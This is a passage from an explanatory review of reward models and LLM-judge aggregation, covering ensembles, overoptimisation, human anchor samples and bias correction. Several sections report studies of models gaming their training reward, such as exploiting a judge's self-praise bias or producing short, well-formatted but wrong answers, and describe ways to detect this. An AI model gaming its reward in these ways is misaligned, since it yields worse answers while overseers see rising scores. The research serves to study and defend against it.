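*Skywork-Reward-V2* also shows how much a reward model depends on the source of its human comparisons. The researchers trained separate reward models on dozens of public preference datasets and tested them on the same seven benchmarks. One dataset contained about 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the site that also supplied the votes in PPE Preference. The table compares the reward model trained on those 100,000 votes with GPT-4o as a single judge.

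| Benchmark | Trained on Arena votes | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference (Arena votes) | 69.4 | 67.7 |
| JudgeBench | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| PPE Correctness | 60.3 | 67.1 |
| RewardBench | 74.5 | 86.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 52.2 | 64.9 |
| RM-Bench | 58.4 | 73.1 |
| RMB | 57.3 | 73.8 |

The reward model beat GPT-4o by 1.7 points on votes from the site its training data came from. It tied with GPT-4o on JudgeBench and lost by 7 to 17 points on the other five benchmarks.

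None of the reward models trained on other datasets beat GPT-4o on the Arena votes. The model trained on a smaller set of Arena votes came closest, at 67.1%, while one trained on all the datasets together reached only 65.5%. So more human comparisons didn't make up for training on comparisons unlike the test votes. GPT-4o is old by late 2026, and a current judge would probably be harder to beat, even for reward models tested on data similar to their training data.

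A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from its own dataset is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on new kinds of prompts. A judge's accuracy also varies between tasks, but it doesn't depend on one collection of votes in the same way.

### How much human data it takes

When human labels are scarce, they may be best used to combine judges' assessments. Cao and colleagues compared fitting attribute weights with fine-tuning the judge, using the same labels for both. Fitting weights did better when labels were few and usually worse when there were many.

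For three of the judges, weights fitted to 32 labels per source (544 in total) did better than fine-tuning on 256 per source (4,352 in total). The fourth judge needed 128 per source. In a separate test on three of the datasets, the benefit of adding labels levelled off after 128 to 256. This suggests that a few hundred labels give most of the benefit of fitted weights, whereas fine-tuning can keep improving with thousands and may eventually overtake them.

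But these tests combined one judge's assessments of many attributes rather than assessments from different models, and some of the labels did not come from humans. The older experiment by Go and colleagues did include an ordinary reward model, but it also used only one judge at a time.

Extra human labels may not help much when people's choices are hard to predict. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the classifiers that Mukherjee and Sitaram trained on judges' activations were right 63.1% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the judges' own verdicts averaged over both orders of the two responses. On HH-RLHF, the classifiers were less accurate than the verdicts, at 55.5% compared with 58.2%. The classifiers improved on the verdicts much more on benchmarks where response length was a good guide to the label, so a large gain from training can partly reflect how the benchmark was built.

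### AI labels against human labels

Other researchers keep the reward model and change only who labels its training data. The best-known early comparison is *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Lee and colleagues, who first released the paper in 2023, trained one reward model on human choices and another on a language model's choices, then used each to train an assistant. Human evaluators liked the two assistants' summaries about equally well.

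Researchers often cite this result as evidence that AI feedback can replace human labels, and Sprejer and colleagues cite it to support their persona labels. But Lee and colleagues didn't use personas or combine several judges' scores. They mainly tested whether people liked the final output, rather than whether the AI labels matched people's choices on each pair. Two reward models can disagree about many close pairs and still train similarly good assistants, especially on a task such as summarisation, where people and language models agree on many of the qualities that matter.

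Later results are less favourable to labelling without people. *Skywork-Reward-V2* tested eight rounds of improvements to training data, with and without human labels to guide the language models that did most of the labelling. The reward model's score rose from 73.0 to 83.0 with human guidance, and from 70.5 to 74.5 without it.

On a private set of human judgements, the 8-billion-parameter reward model trained with human guidance agreed with people 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 72.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A 1.7-billion-parameter version reached only 71.0%, so carefully prepared data didn't make up for its small size. The researchers couldn't afford to run their fully automatic method with the strongest reasoning models of 2025, and today's models might reduce the gap.

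## Training a model against combined judge scores

A developer can train a language model on combined judge scores directly or indirectly. In the direct method, the judges score every answer the model writes during reinforcement learning, and the aggregator turns their scores into the reward. In the indirect method, the aggregator labels a large set of answer pairs in advance. The developer then trains an ordinary reward model on those labels, and only the reward model scores answers during reinforcement learning.

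### Training a reward model on the aggregator's labels

An aggregator can supply a probability as well as a verdict. Let p be its probability that A beats B, and let Δ = r_A − r_B be the difference between the reward model's scores. The *soft-label loss* for the pair is

−[p log σ(Δ) + (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)].

When p is 1, this is the ordinary loss for a person who chose A. In general, the slope of the loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p, so the loss is smallest when σ(Δ) equals p. A fitted Bradley–Terry aggregator computes p as σ(f(s_A) − f(s_B)), which puts the minimum at

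r_A − r_B = f(s_A) − f(s_B).

The reward model therefore learns to predict, from the text alone, the score difference that the aggregator f computes from the judges' scores. The developer can still use human comparisons to fit f first. Training the reward model then distills the judges and f into a single network.

If the aggregator gives A a probability of 0.57, training on that soft label pushes the reward model toward a score difference of about 0.3. A hard label of "A" would train it as if everyone preferred A. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used hard labels from a large reward model, then rescaled the trained models' scores against a set of soft labels because the hard labels had left out the labeller's confidence. Soft labels help only if the aggregator's probability estimates the share of people who prefer A. Dawid and Skene's model,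 by contrast, gives the probability that A is the one true answer, which can be much closer to 0 or 1.

Training a reward model on the judges' labels is usually faster than calling the judges during training, and it can need fewer judgements. A small training run of 300 steps with 256 answers each produces 76,800 answers. Ten judges would make 768,000 judgements, which could cost up to about $7,700 at one cent each, and the next run would cost the same again. Labelling 20,000 pairs takes 400,000 judgements, but the developer can reuse the resulting reward model. *AgentTune* (2026), which describes a training system for AI agents, recommends its judge mainly for evaluation, because calling it for every answer would slow training a lot and add little signal. The system offers a compact text classifier for use during training instead. *JudgePanel* (2026) takes a similar approach and trains one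 small judge to imitate a panel's deliberation.

An advantage of the direct route is that the judges score each new answer as the model changes. A reward model has to extrapolate from the older answers in its training data, and it may have learned to reward a feature that only correlated with the aggregator's scores, such as length.

### Why accuracy on a test set isn't enough

A fixed test set measures how often a score is right about existing answers. Training a model against that score makes high-scoring answers more common, including those scored highly by mistake.

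Suppose a judge is wrong about one answer in 1,000 and gives that answer its top score. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of 10 answers will pick a misjudged one about 1% of the time. With 1,000 answers, this happens 63% of the time, although the judge's accuracy is still 99.9%. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, saw a case of this in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained exploited a judge with 97.9% test accuracy more often than one with 93.3%.

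Gao and colleagues measured the general pattern, called *overoptimisation*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, treated its scores as the truth, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised answers against the smaller models, those models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and later fell.

Their formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's answers have moved from its starting point. For picking the best of n answers, the true score is

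R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α reflects the early gain and β the growing loss from the reward model's errors. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score in the first formula peaks at 1 when the developer picks the best of about 150 answers, and falls to 0.75 with the best of about 22,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the true scores.

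Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores can't explain the fall in quality. If a score were true quality plus that kind of noise, choosing answers with higher scores would always raise average quality, though by less than the scores rose. A decline requires another kind of error, such as one that gets worse as answers become more unusual.

Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods like DPO, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the effect of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Their experiments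 used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the best true score closely followed √log M.

That is slow growth, since 500 times as many comparisons raises √log M by only 40%. These experiments also treat the labeller's own standard as the truth. More labels from an aggregator therefore make a reward model safer to optimise by the aggregator's standard, but they don't change any gap between the aggregator's judgments and people's.

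### Mean, minimum and uncertainty penalty

Researchers first tried combining scores as a defence with *reward-model ensembles*, sets of reward models that score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining k scores:

- mean: (R_1 + … + R_k)/k
- minimum: the lowest of R_1, …, R_k
- uncertainty-penalised: mean − λ × variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

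The table applies them to four invented answers, with λ = 0.3.

| Answer | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Good, but one scorer is too harsh | 8, 8, 5 | 7.0 | 5 | 6.4 |
| Bad, but fools two scorers | 10, 10, 4 | 8.0 | 4 | 5.6 |
| Bad, but fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

Among the first three answers, the mean picks the bad one. Averaging protects against small errors that cancel out, but not against a few very inflated scores. The minimum avoids the bad answer because one scorer rated it low, but it also rejects the good answer, since a single low score is enough to rule an answer out. The uncertainty penalty picks the good answer here, but a larger λ would have made it as conservative as the minimum. If the fourth answer is available, all three rules pick it, because nothing in its scores reveals the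 error.

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true scores. When they picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or using an uncertainty penalty did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

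Full ensembles are expensive, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three output layers on one shared network, which also reduced overoptimisation.

The fourth row of the table shows the main weakness of ensembles. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that combining reward models does not remove the errors they share. The paper explains this by splitting the scorers' errors into a part that makes the scorers disagree, which cancels in the average, and a part that shifts the average, which a search for high scores can exploit. The second part could be large for AI judges, since they often make the same mistakes.

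The rules also need care when the judges have different rubrics. The reward models in an ensemble estimate the same thing, so disagreement suggests one of them is wrong. If a conciseness judge gives an answer 4 and a depth judge gives it 1, both may be right, and an uncertainty penalty would lower the answer's reward for being short. It makes more sense to apply these rules to several judges with the same rubric, then combine the results across rubrics with fitted weights.

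### Training on several judges

The clearest test of judge ensembles as a training reward is *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. Each judge rated answers against the same rubric. The table gives scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
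|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean with filter | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, mean with filter | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted with filter | 0.364 |

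The plain mean of the judges' scores did worse than DeepSeek alone. The filter excludes answers on which the two judges differ by more than 30% of the rating scale, about 5% of answers for the first pair. The confidence weighting counts a judge's score less when the judge spreads its probability over several ratings. The filter and the weighting together beat the best single judge by 0.025.

That gain may not be reliable. On a subset of 1,000 prompts, lowering the filter's threshold from 30% to 25% reduced the score by 0.029, and raising it to 35% reduced the score by 0.057. Both drops were larger than the whole gain. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader, although the method still came first when another company's model regraded the answers. On graduate-level science questions, the method led by 0.412 to 0.406, which was not statistically significant. Liu and colleagues warn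 that the filter could discard an answer because a single judge correctly flagged a safety problem.

#### When the weights cause the problem

Combining scores can do harm even when every score is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with equal rewards for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. Format and length were easier to learn, so the model learned to write short, correctly formatted answers that were mostly wrong. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the share of correct answers fell from 26% to 9%.

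Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 55.9% before training to 37.5% after it. Doubling the weight on correctness relative to the other two rewards raised the result only to 45.9%. Adjusting the weights during training, to favor any reward that lagged, fluctuated or stopped improving, raised it to 60.7%. This adjustment helped much less when the rewards were ArmoRM's ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence (79.5 compared with 78.9 out of 100, as rated by ArmoRM), because those ratings tend to rise together.

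Changing an aggregator's weights during training is awkward if they were fitted to human comparisons. The fitted weights estimate how people trade one quality against another, so a model trained with different weights is no longer optimised for that estimate.

#### When the judge or the rubric is wrong

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied training with faulty scores in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They added a known bias to a judge so they could pinpoint when a model began to exploit it. Training with the unmodified judge raised a model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the reward included a bonus for self-praise in answers, the score fell to 36.1. The model exploited the added bias in six of eight set-ups, starting between steps 68 and 478, so a short trial run could easily have ended before the exploitation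 began.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared training against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with training against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the rubric criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and measured the share that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, much like Gao's curve.

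The rubric was also a problem, even with the stronger judge. The three reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Adding more judges with the same rubric would probably have led to the same result.

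The effect of this training varies by subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), two judges without a rubric both preferred the untrained model in medical consultations but the trained one in dialogue and writing. A judge from the same family as the training judge found less damage in the medical answers, so models related to the training judge are a poor choice for checking the results.

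*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for such problems during training. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to unfamiliar prompts, and a widening gap between their scores is a warning. This can catch a model exploiting a weak judge, but it would miss errors that both judges share and anything the rubric leaves out.

### Harmlessness as a fixed constraint

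An aggregator fitted mostly to harmless answers may give harmlessness almost no weight, and training a model against it can then make the model's answers harmful.

Suppose the weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.05 for harmlessness, and a user asks for something dangerous. A refusal scores 1 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, while a full answer scores 4 and 0. The aggregator scores the full answer higher by 0.8 × 3 − 0.05 × 4 = 2.2. In the ideal solution for reinforcement learning, this difference multiplies the odds of the full answer against the refusal by about 9 when β, the strength of training, is 1, and by about 60,000 when β is 5. The harmlessness judge scored both answers correctly, but the refusal would score higher overall only if that judge's weight were above 0.6.

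Sprejer and colleagues propose their aggregator as a possible reward model, although they didn't train a language model with it. They also suggest that developers could use its importance rankings to find and remove redundant judges. Harmlessness ranked near the bottom. Removing a judge of rare but serious harms on that basis would be a mistake, because such a judge is useful for answers that hardly appear in the data used to fit the aggregator.

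A reasonable reply is that developers don't have to learn the importance of harmlessness from preference data. They can make it a fixed constraint, as Faustino suggests, by giving the lowest possible reward to any answer below a set harmlessness score and using the fitted weights only for answers that pass. *AgentTune* includes a similar rule for a different problem, capping the judge's score at 0.2 if an answer shares no words with the documents that an agent retrieved.

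With a constraint, the result no longer depends on the fitted weight, but it still depends on the judge. Training may still produce harmful answers that the judge scores just above the threshold. Using the minimum score from several harmlessness judges would make this less likely, but the model would also refuse more acceptable requests. The filter for disagreements should not apply to these judges, because a lone low score may come from the only judge that detected the harm.

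In the indirect route, the reward model is also unlikely to learn the constraint if few of the labelled pairs contain an answer that breaks it. The developer can add more such pairs, or keep the harmlessness judges running during reinforcement learning and use the reward model for everything else.

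## Using a small human sample to check and correct simulated labels

A developer who trains on simulated preference labels can pay people to label a few hundred of the same pairs. With this *human anchor sample*, the developer can measure how far the simulated labels differ from people's choices, then correct the labels, restrict their use or reject them.

### Choosing the people and the pairs

The developer first has to decide whose preferences the labels should match. Experts and crowd workers often choose differently, so a judge that matches one group may not match the other. Kutzner and colleagues recommend stating the population and the intended use in advance, and setting the largest acceptable discrepancy before looking at the results. A developer who sets the limit afterwards may choose one that the labels already meet. Chidichimo and colleagues set no universal pass mark, because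 different uses need different evidence.

The pairs people label should be a random sample of those the developer wants labelled. If people label only clear-cut pairs, agreement between the human and simulated labels will look too high. People should also see the pairs in the format the developer cares about, since small changes in presentation can alter their answers. Kutzner and colleagues cite a survey that asked people how satisfied they were with life in general and with one part of it. The correlation between the two answers was about 0.32 when the questions came in one order and 0.67 in the other.

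At least three people should label each pair, so that the developer can measure how often people agree with each other. Having some of them judge the same pairs twice shows how consistent each person is, which limits how well any method could predict that person's choices. For persona labels, a useful baseline is the same model without a persona, because the persona is only worth using if it brings the labels closer to people's. Pairs used to choose a prompt or fit weights can't also be used to test the method.

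### The alternative annotator test

An agreement rate of 70% might be excellent on one task and poor on another, depending on how often people agree. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with individual people. The test asks whether the judge represents a group about as well as one of its members does:

1. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
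2. Leave out one person. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people who agree with the judge, and the share who agree with the person left out.
3. Calculate the judge's *advantage probability*, the share of items on which the judge's score is at least as high as the person's. Do the same for the person. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's advantage probability is significantly higher than the person's minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
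5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for making several comparisons.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three experts label 100 pairs. With the first expert left out, the judge and that expert tie on 70 pairs, the judge does better on 12 and the expert does better on 18. Their advantage probabilities are 0.82 and 0.88, a difference of 0.06 with a standard error of about 0.055. The judge wins this comparison with an allowance of 0.2 (p ≈ 0.006), even though the expert did better more often, but not with an allowance of 0.1 (p ≈ 0.23).

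The result depends heavily on the allowance. When Calderon and colleagues tested four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset with an allowance above 0.3, and nearly all failed with one below 0.05. A pass means that the judge is good enough for its price, and the recommended allowance is largest when the judge replaces experts.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some choice of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset in which people chose between AI models' answers. GPT-4o matched the majority on 68% of those items and had an average advantage probability of 0.77, but it didn't win against any of the three experts. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

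A judge can also pass without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. In one part of SummEval, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score. Mistral-7B, which also gave mostly top scores, had an advantage probability of 0.87, while the other models had about 0.45. Similarly, a harmlessness judge that gave every answer full marks could pass on a dataset with few harmful answers. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels.

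### A judge of persuasive arguments

*STATe-of-Thoughts*, published in February 2026, applies part of this test to GPT-5-mini as a judge of arguments for banning single-use plastics. For comparison, 288 people each chose the more persuasive argument in ten pairs from a set of 50. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 72.0% of pairs, while two people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. The judge's advantage probability was 0.841.

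The first two figures are not directly comparable because a majority vote is easier to predict than one person's choice. On average, 65.2% of people sided with the majority, so no fixed set of verdicts could match individuals more often than that. The study's figures imply that GPT-5-mini matched a randomly chosen person about 61% of the time, which is more often than another person would and fairly close to the 65.2% limit.

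The 0.841 is also hard to interpret without a baseline. With only two options, the judge ties with the left-out person whenever they make the same choice, so even random guessing scores well. The table compares GPT-5-mini's score with the scores three other judges would get, calculated from the study's agreement figures.

| Judge | Advantage probability |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | about 0.67 |
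| Another person from the same group | about 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.841 |
| Always choosing the majority's answer | 1.00 |

GPT-5-mini therefore seems slightly better than one more participant at representing the group, but the evidence is limited. With 50 pairs, the 72.0% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The researchers also took about a third of the pairs from each of three groups, those the judge had scored as close, moderately different and very different, so the pairs weren't a simple random sample.

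Ten pairs per person were too few for the individual significance tests, so the researchers treated the share of people the judge beat as uninformative and didn't report a pass or a fail.

### When different people label different pairs

Most preference datasets have the same problem, because many people each label a few pairs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for this case. For each item, it draws three human labels at random and replaces one with the judge's. It then measures how much the replacement changes agreement among the three labels across the whole dataset, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The judge passes if it is statistically clear that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%.

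In the main test, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. One image dataset had known correct labels, which allowed a check on the test itself. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

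On MultiPref, the dataset of AI answers labelled by crowd workers and experts, agreement among people was 0.28. Replacing one person's label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised agreement to 0.33, while using GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.24. So even recent models differ in how well they can substitute for another human annotator.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because the 10% allowance grows with disagreement. In their simulations, a judge that guessed at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Human agreement was below 0.2 in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, such as images and speech, and was 0.118 in the argument study. On a different persuasion dataset, where human agreement was 0.31, none of the 11 judges passed.

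### Disagreement and minority views

Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets a perfect advantage probability if it always chooses the majority's answer. Such a judge's labels contain no disagreement, so passing the test isn't evidence that the labels reproduce the split in human choices needed to fit a Bradley–Terry model, or any individual's preferences.

In 49 of the 71 passing cases in Omar and colleagues' main test, adding the judge's label increased agreement. This is good if the aim is one reliable label per item, but it may also be a warning that the judge removes real differences of opinion. The researchers offer a stricter version of the test, in which a judge also fails if it increases agreement by too much.

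They also ran the original version separately for 13 demographic groups in DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations. Four models passed with all annotators pooled, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna all failed with Latinx annotators. A failure means only that the data didn't show that replacing the annotators with the model was acceptable.

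Both tests compare the judge with one person, but developers often want to replace all their annotators. A judge that is as accurate as the average person can still do more harm if it labels every pair, because its biases don't average out the way different people's can.

### Prediction-powered inference

If the simulated labels are biased, an anchor sample can correct an average calculated from them, a method called *prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023). Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new version of an assistant to the old one. In each pair, answer A comes from the new version and answer B from the old. A judge prefers A in 60% of 10,000 pairs. People also label a random 200 of the pairs, one person per pair. On these 200, the judge prefers A 62% of the time and people prefer A 54% of the time.

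The judge is 8 points too favourable to the new version on the anchor sample, so the developer subtracts 8 points from the full result:

corrected share = 60% + (54% − 62%) = 52%.

The uncertainty comes from both samples. Counting a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as 0, the standard error is

√(v_J/N + v_D/n),

where v_J is the variance of the judge's N choices and v_D is the variance of the difference between the person's choice and the judge's on the n anchor pairs. If the two disagree on 20% of the anchor pairs, v_D is 0.20 − 0.08², or about 0.194. The standard error is then √(0.24/10,000 + 0.194/200) = 0.031, which gives a 95% interval of about ±6 points.

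The 200 human labels alone would give 54%, with an interval of about ±7 points. Adding the 10,000 judge labels narrows the interval to about ±6 points, roughly what 50 more human labels would do. At Lambert's prices, 50 human comparisons cost $50 or more and the judge labels cost up to $100, so the judge might not save money. Correcting the judge's bias matters more than the added precision. Without the anchor sample, the judge's result of 60%, with an interval of ±1 point, would have looked like a clear win for the new version. The corrected interval runs from 46% to 58%, so it is unclear which version people prefer.

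The gain is small because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 anchor pairs. Even a million judge labels would barely narrow the interval. A more accurate judge would help much more. If the judge and people disagreed on only 5% of pairs, with errors equally common in both directions, the interval would be about ±3 points, the same as with about 900 human labels alone.

With 30% disagreement, the interval would be nearly ±8 points, wider than it would be without the judge. That much disagreement is realistic for individual votes, since the best models in the website study predicted only about 70% of them. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids widening the interval by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative. In the main example, PPI++ would narrow the interval to about ±5.6 points.

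### Correcting the labels themselves

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average, but a reward model learns from the label on each pair. In the example, the developer knows that the judge chooses A too often, but not on which pairs. Changing 800 randomly chosen "A" labels to "B" would lower the share of "A" labels to 52%. But people chose A on about 77% of the anchor pairs that the judge labelled "A", so this would correct about 180 labels and make about 620 correct ones wrong.

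The developer can instead use the anchor sample to make the labels less confident. People agreed with the judge 77% of the time when it chose A and 84% of the time when it chose B. The developer can therefore train the reward model on probabilities of 0.77 and 0.16 for A, instead of 1 and 0. This avoids training the model as if every verdict were unanimous, but it doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong.

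More targeted corrections need a known pattern in the errors. If the judge prefers longer answers more than people do, the developer can estimate the difference from the anchor sample and adjust every label according to the lengths of the two answers. Human ratings can also identify which of CARE's factors represents quality. For an aggregator with few weights, the developer can correct the training loss in the same way as the average:

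loss = judge loss on all pairs + (human loss − judge loss) on the anchor pairs.

This can work for ten weights, but 200 pairs are far too few to correct everything a network with billions of parameters might learn from the judge.

If the errors are concentrated in one kind of prompt, such as medical advice, the developer can pay people to label those prompts and use simulated labels for the others. Labels that match people's choices only on average may still be good enough for ranking whole models. The developer shouldn't train on simulated labels that predict people's choices no better than a simple rule, such as always choosing the longer answer.

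### Mixing human and simulated labels in training

Developers can also train on both human and AI labels. Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a system for choosing which pairs people should label. They used MultiPref, a dataset with both kinds of label, to train a model that predicts how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance. Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures scored higher on RewardBench than those trained on only human or only AI labels.

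Miranda and colleagues found that human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns, so sending people the hardest pairs may not be the best rule. One possible reason is that a single human label on a difficult pair may be little better than a guess. In Jha's later analysis of MultiPref, two experts gave different labels on half of the pairs. If 60% of people prefer A, one person picks the majority's answer 60% of the time, a vote of three people 65%, and a vote of nine 73%. Difficult pairs may therefore need several human labels each, which reduces the savings.

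Ashok and May (2025), in *A Little Human Data Goes a Long Way*, replaced human training examples with synthetic ones in eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets. Replacing up to 90% of the examples reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% caused a sharp drop. Adding as few as 125 human examples reliably improved models trained only on synthetic data.

Sprejer and colleagues cite this result in support of synthetic data, but they trained their aggregator on persona ratings alone, the case where Ashok and May found the largest loss. The result also may not carry over to preferences, because fact-checking and question answering have correct answers. The closest evidence for preferences comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose reward model improved much more when human labels guided the language models' labelling. That supports keeping people involved, but *Skywork-Reward-V2*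 took far more human effort than a few hundred labels, so it doesn't show that 125 would be enough.
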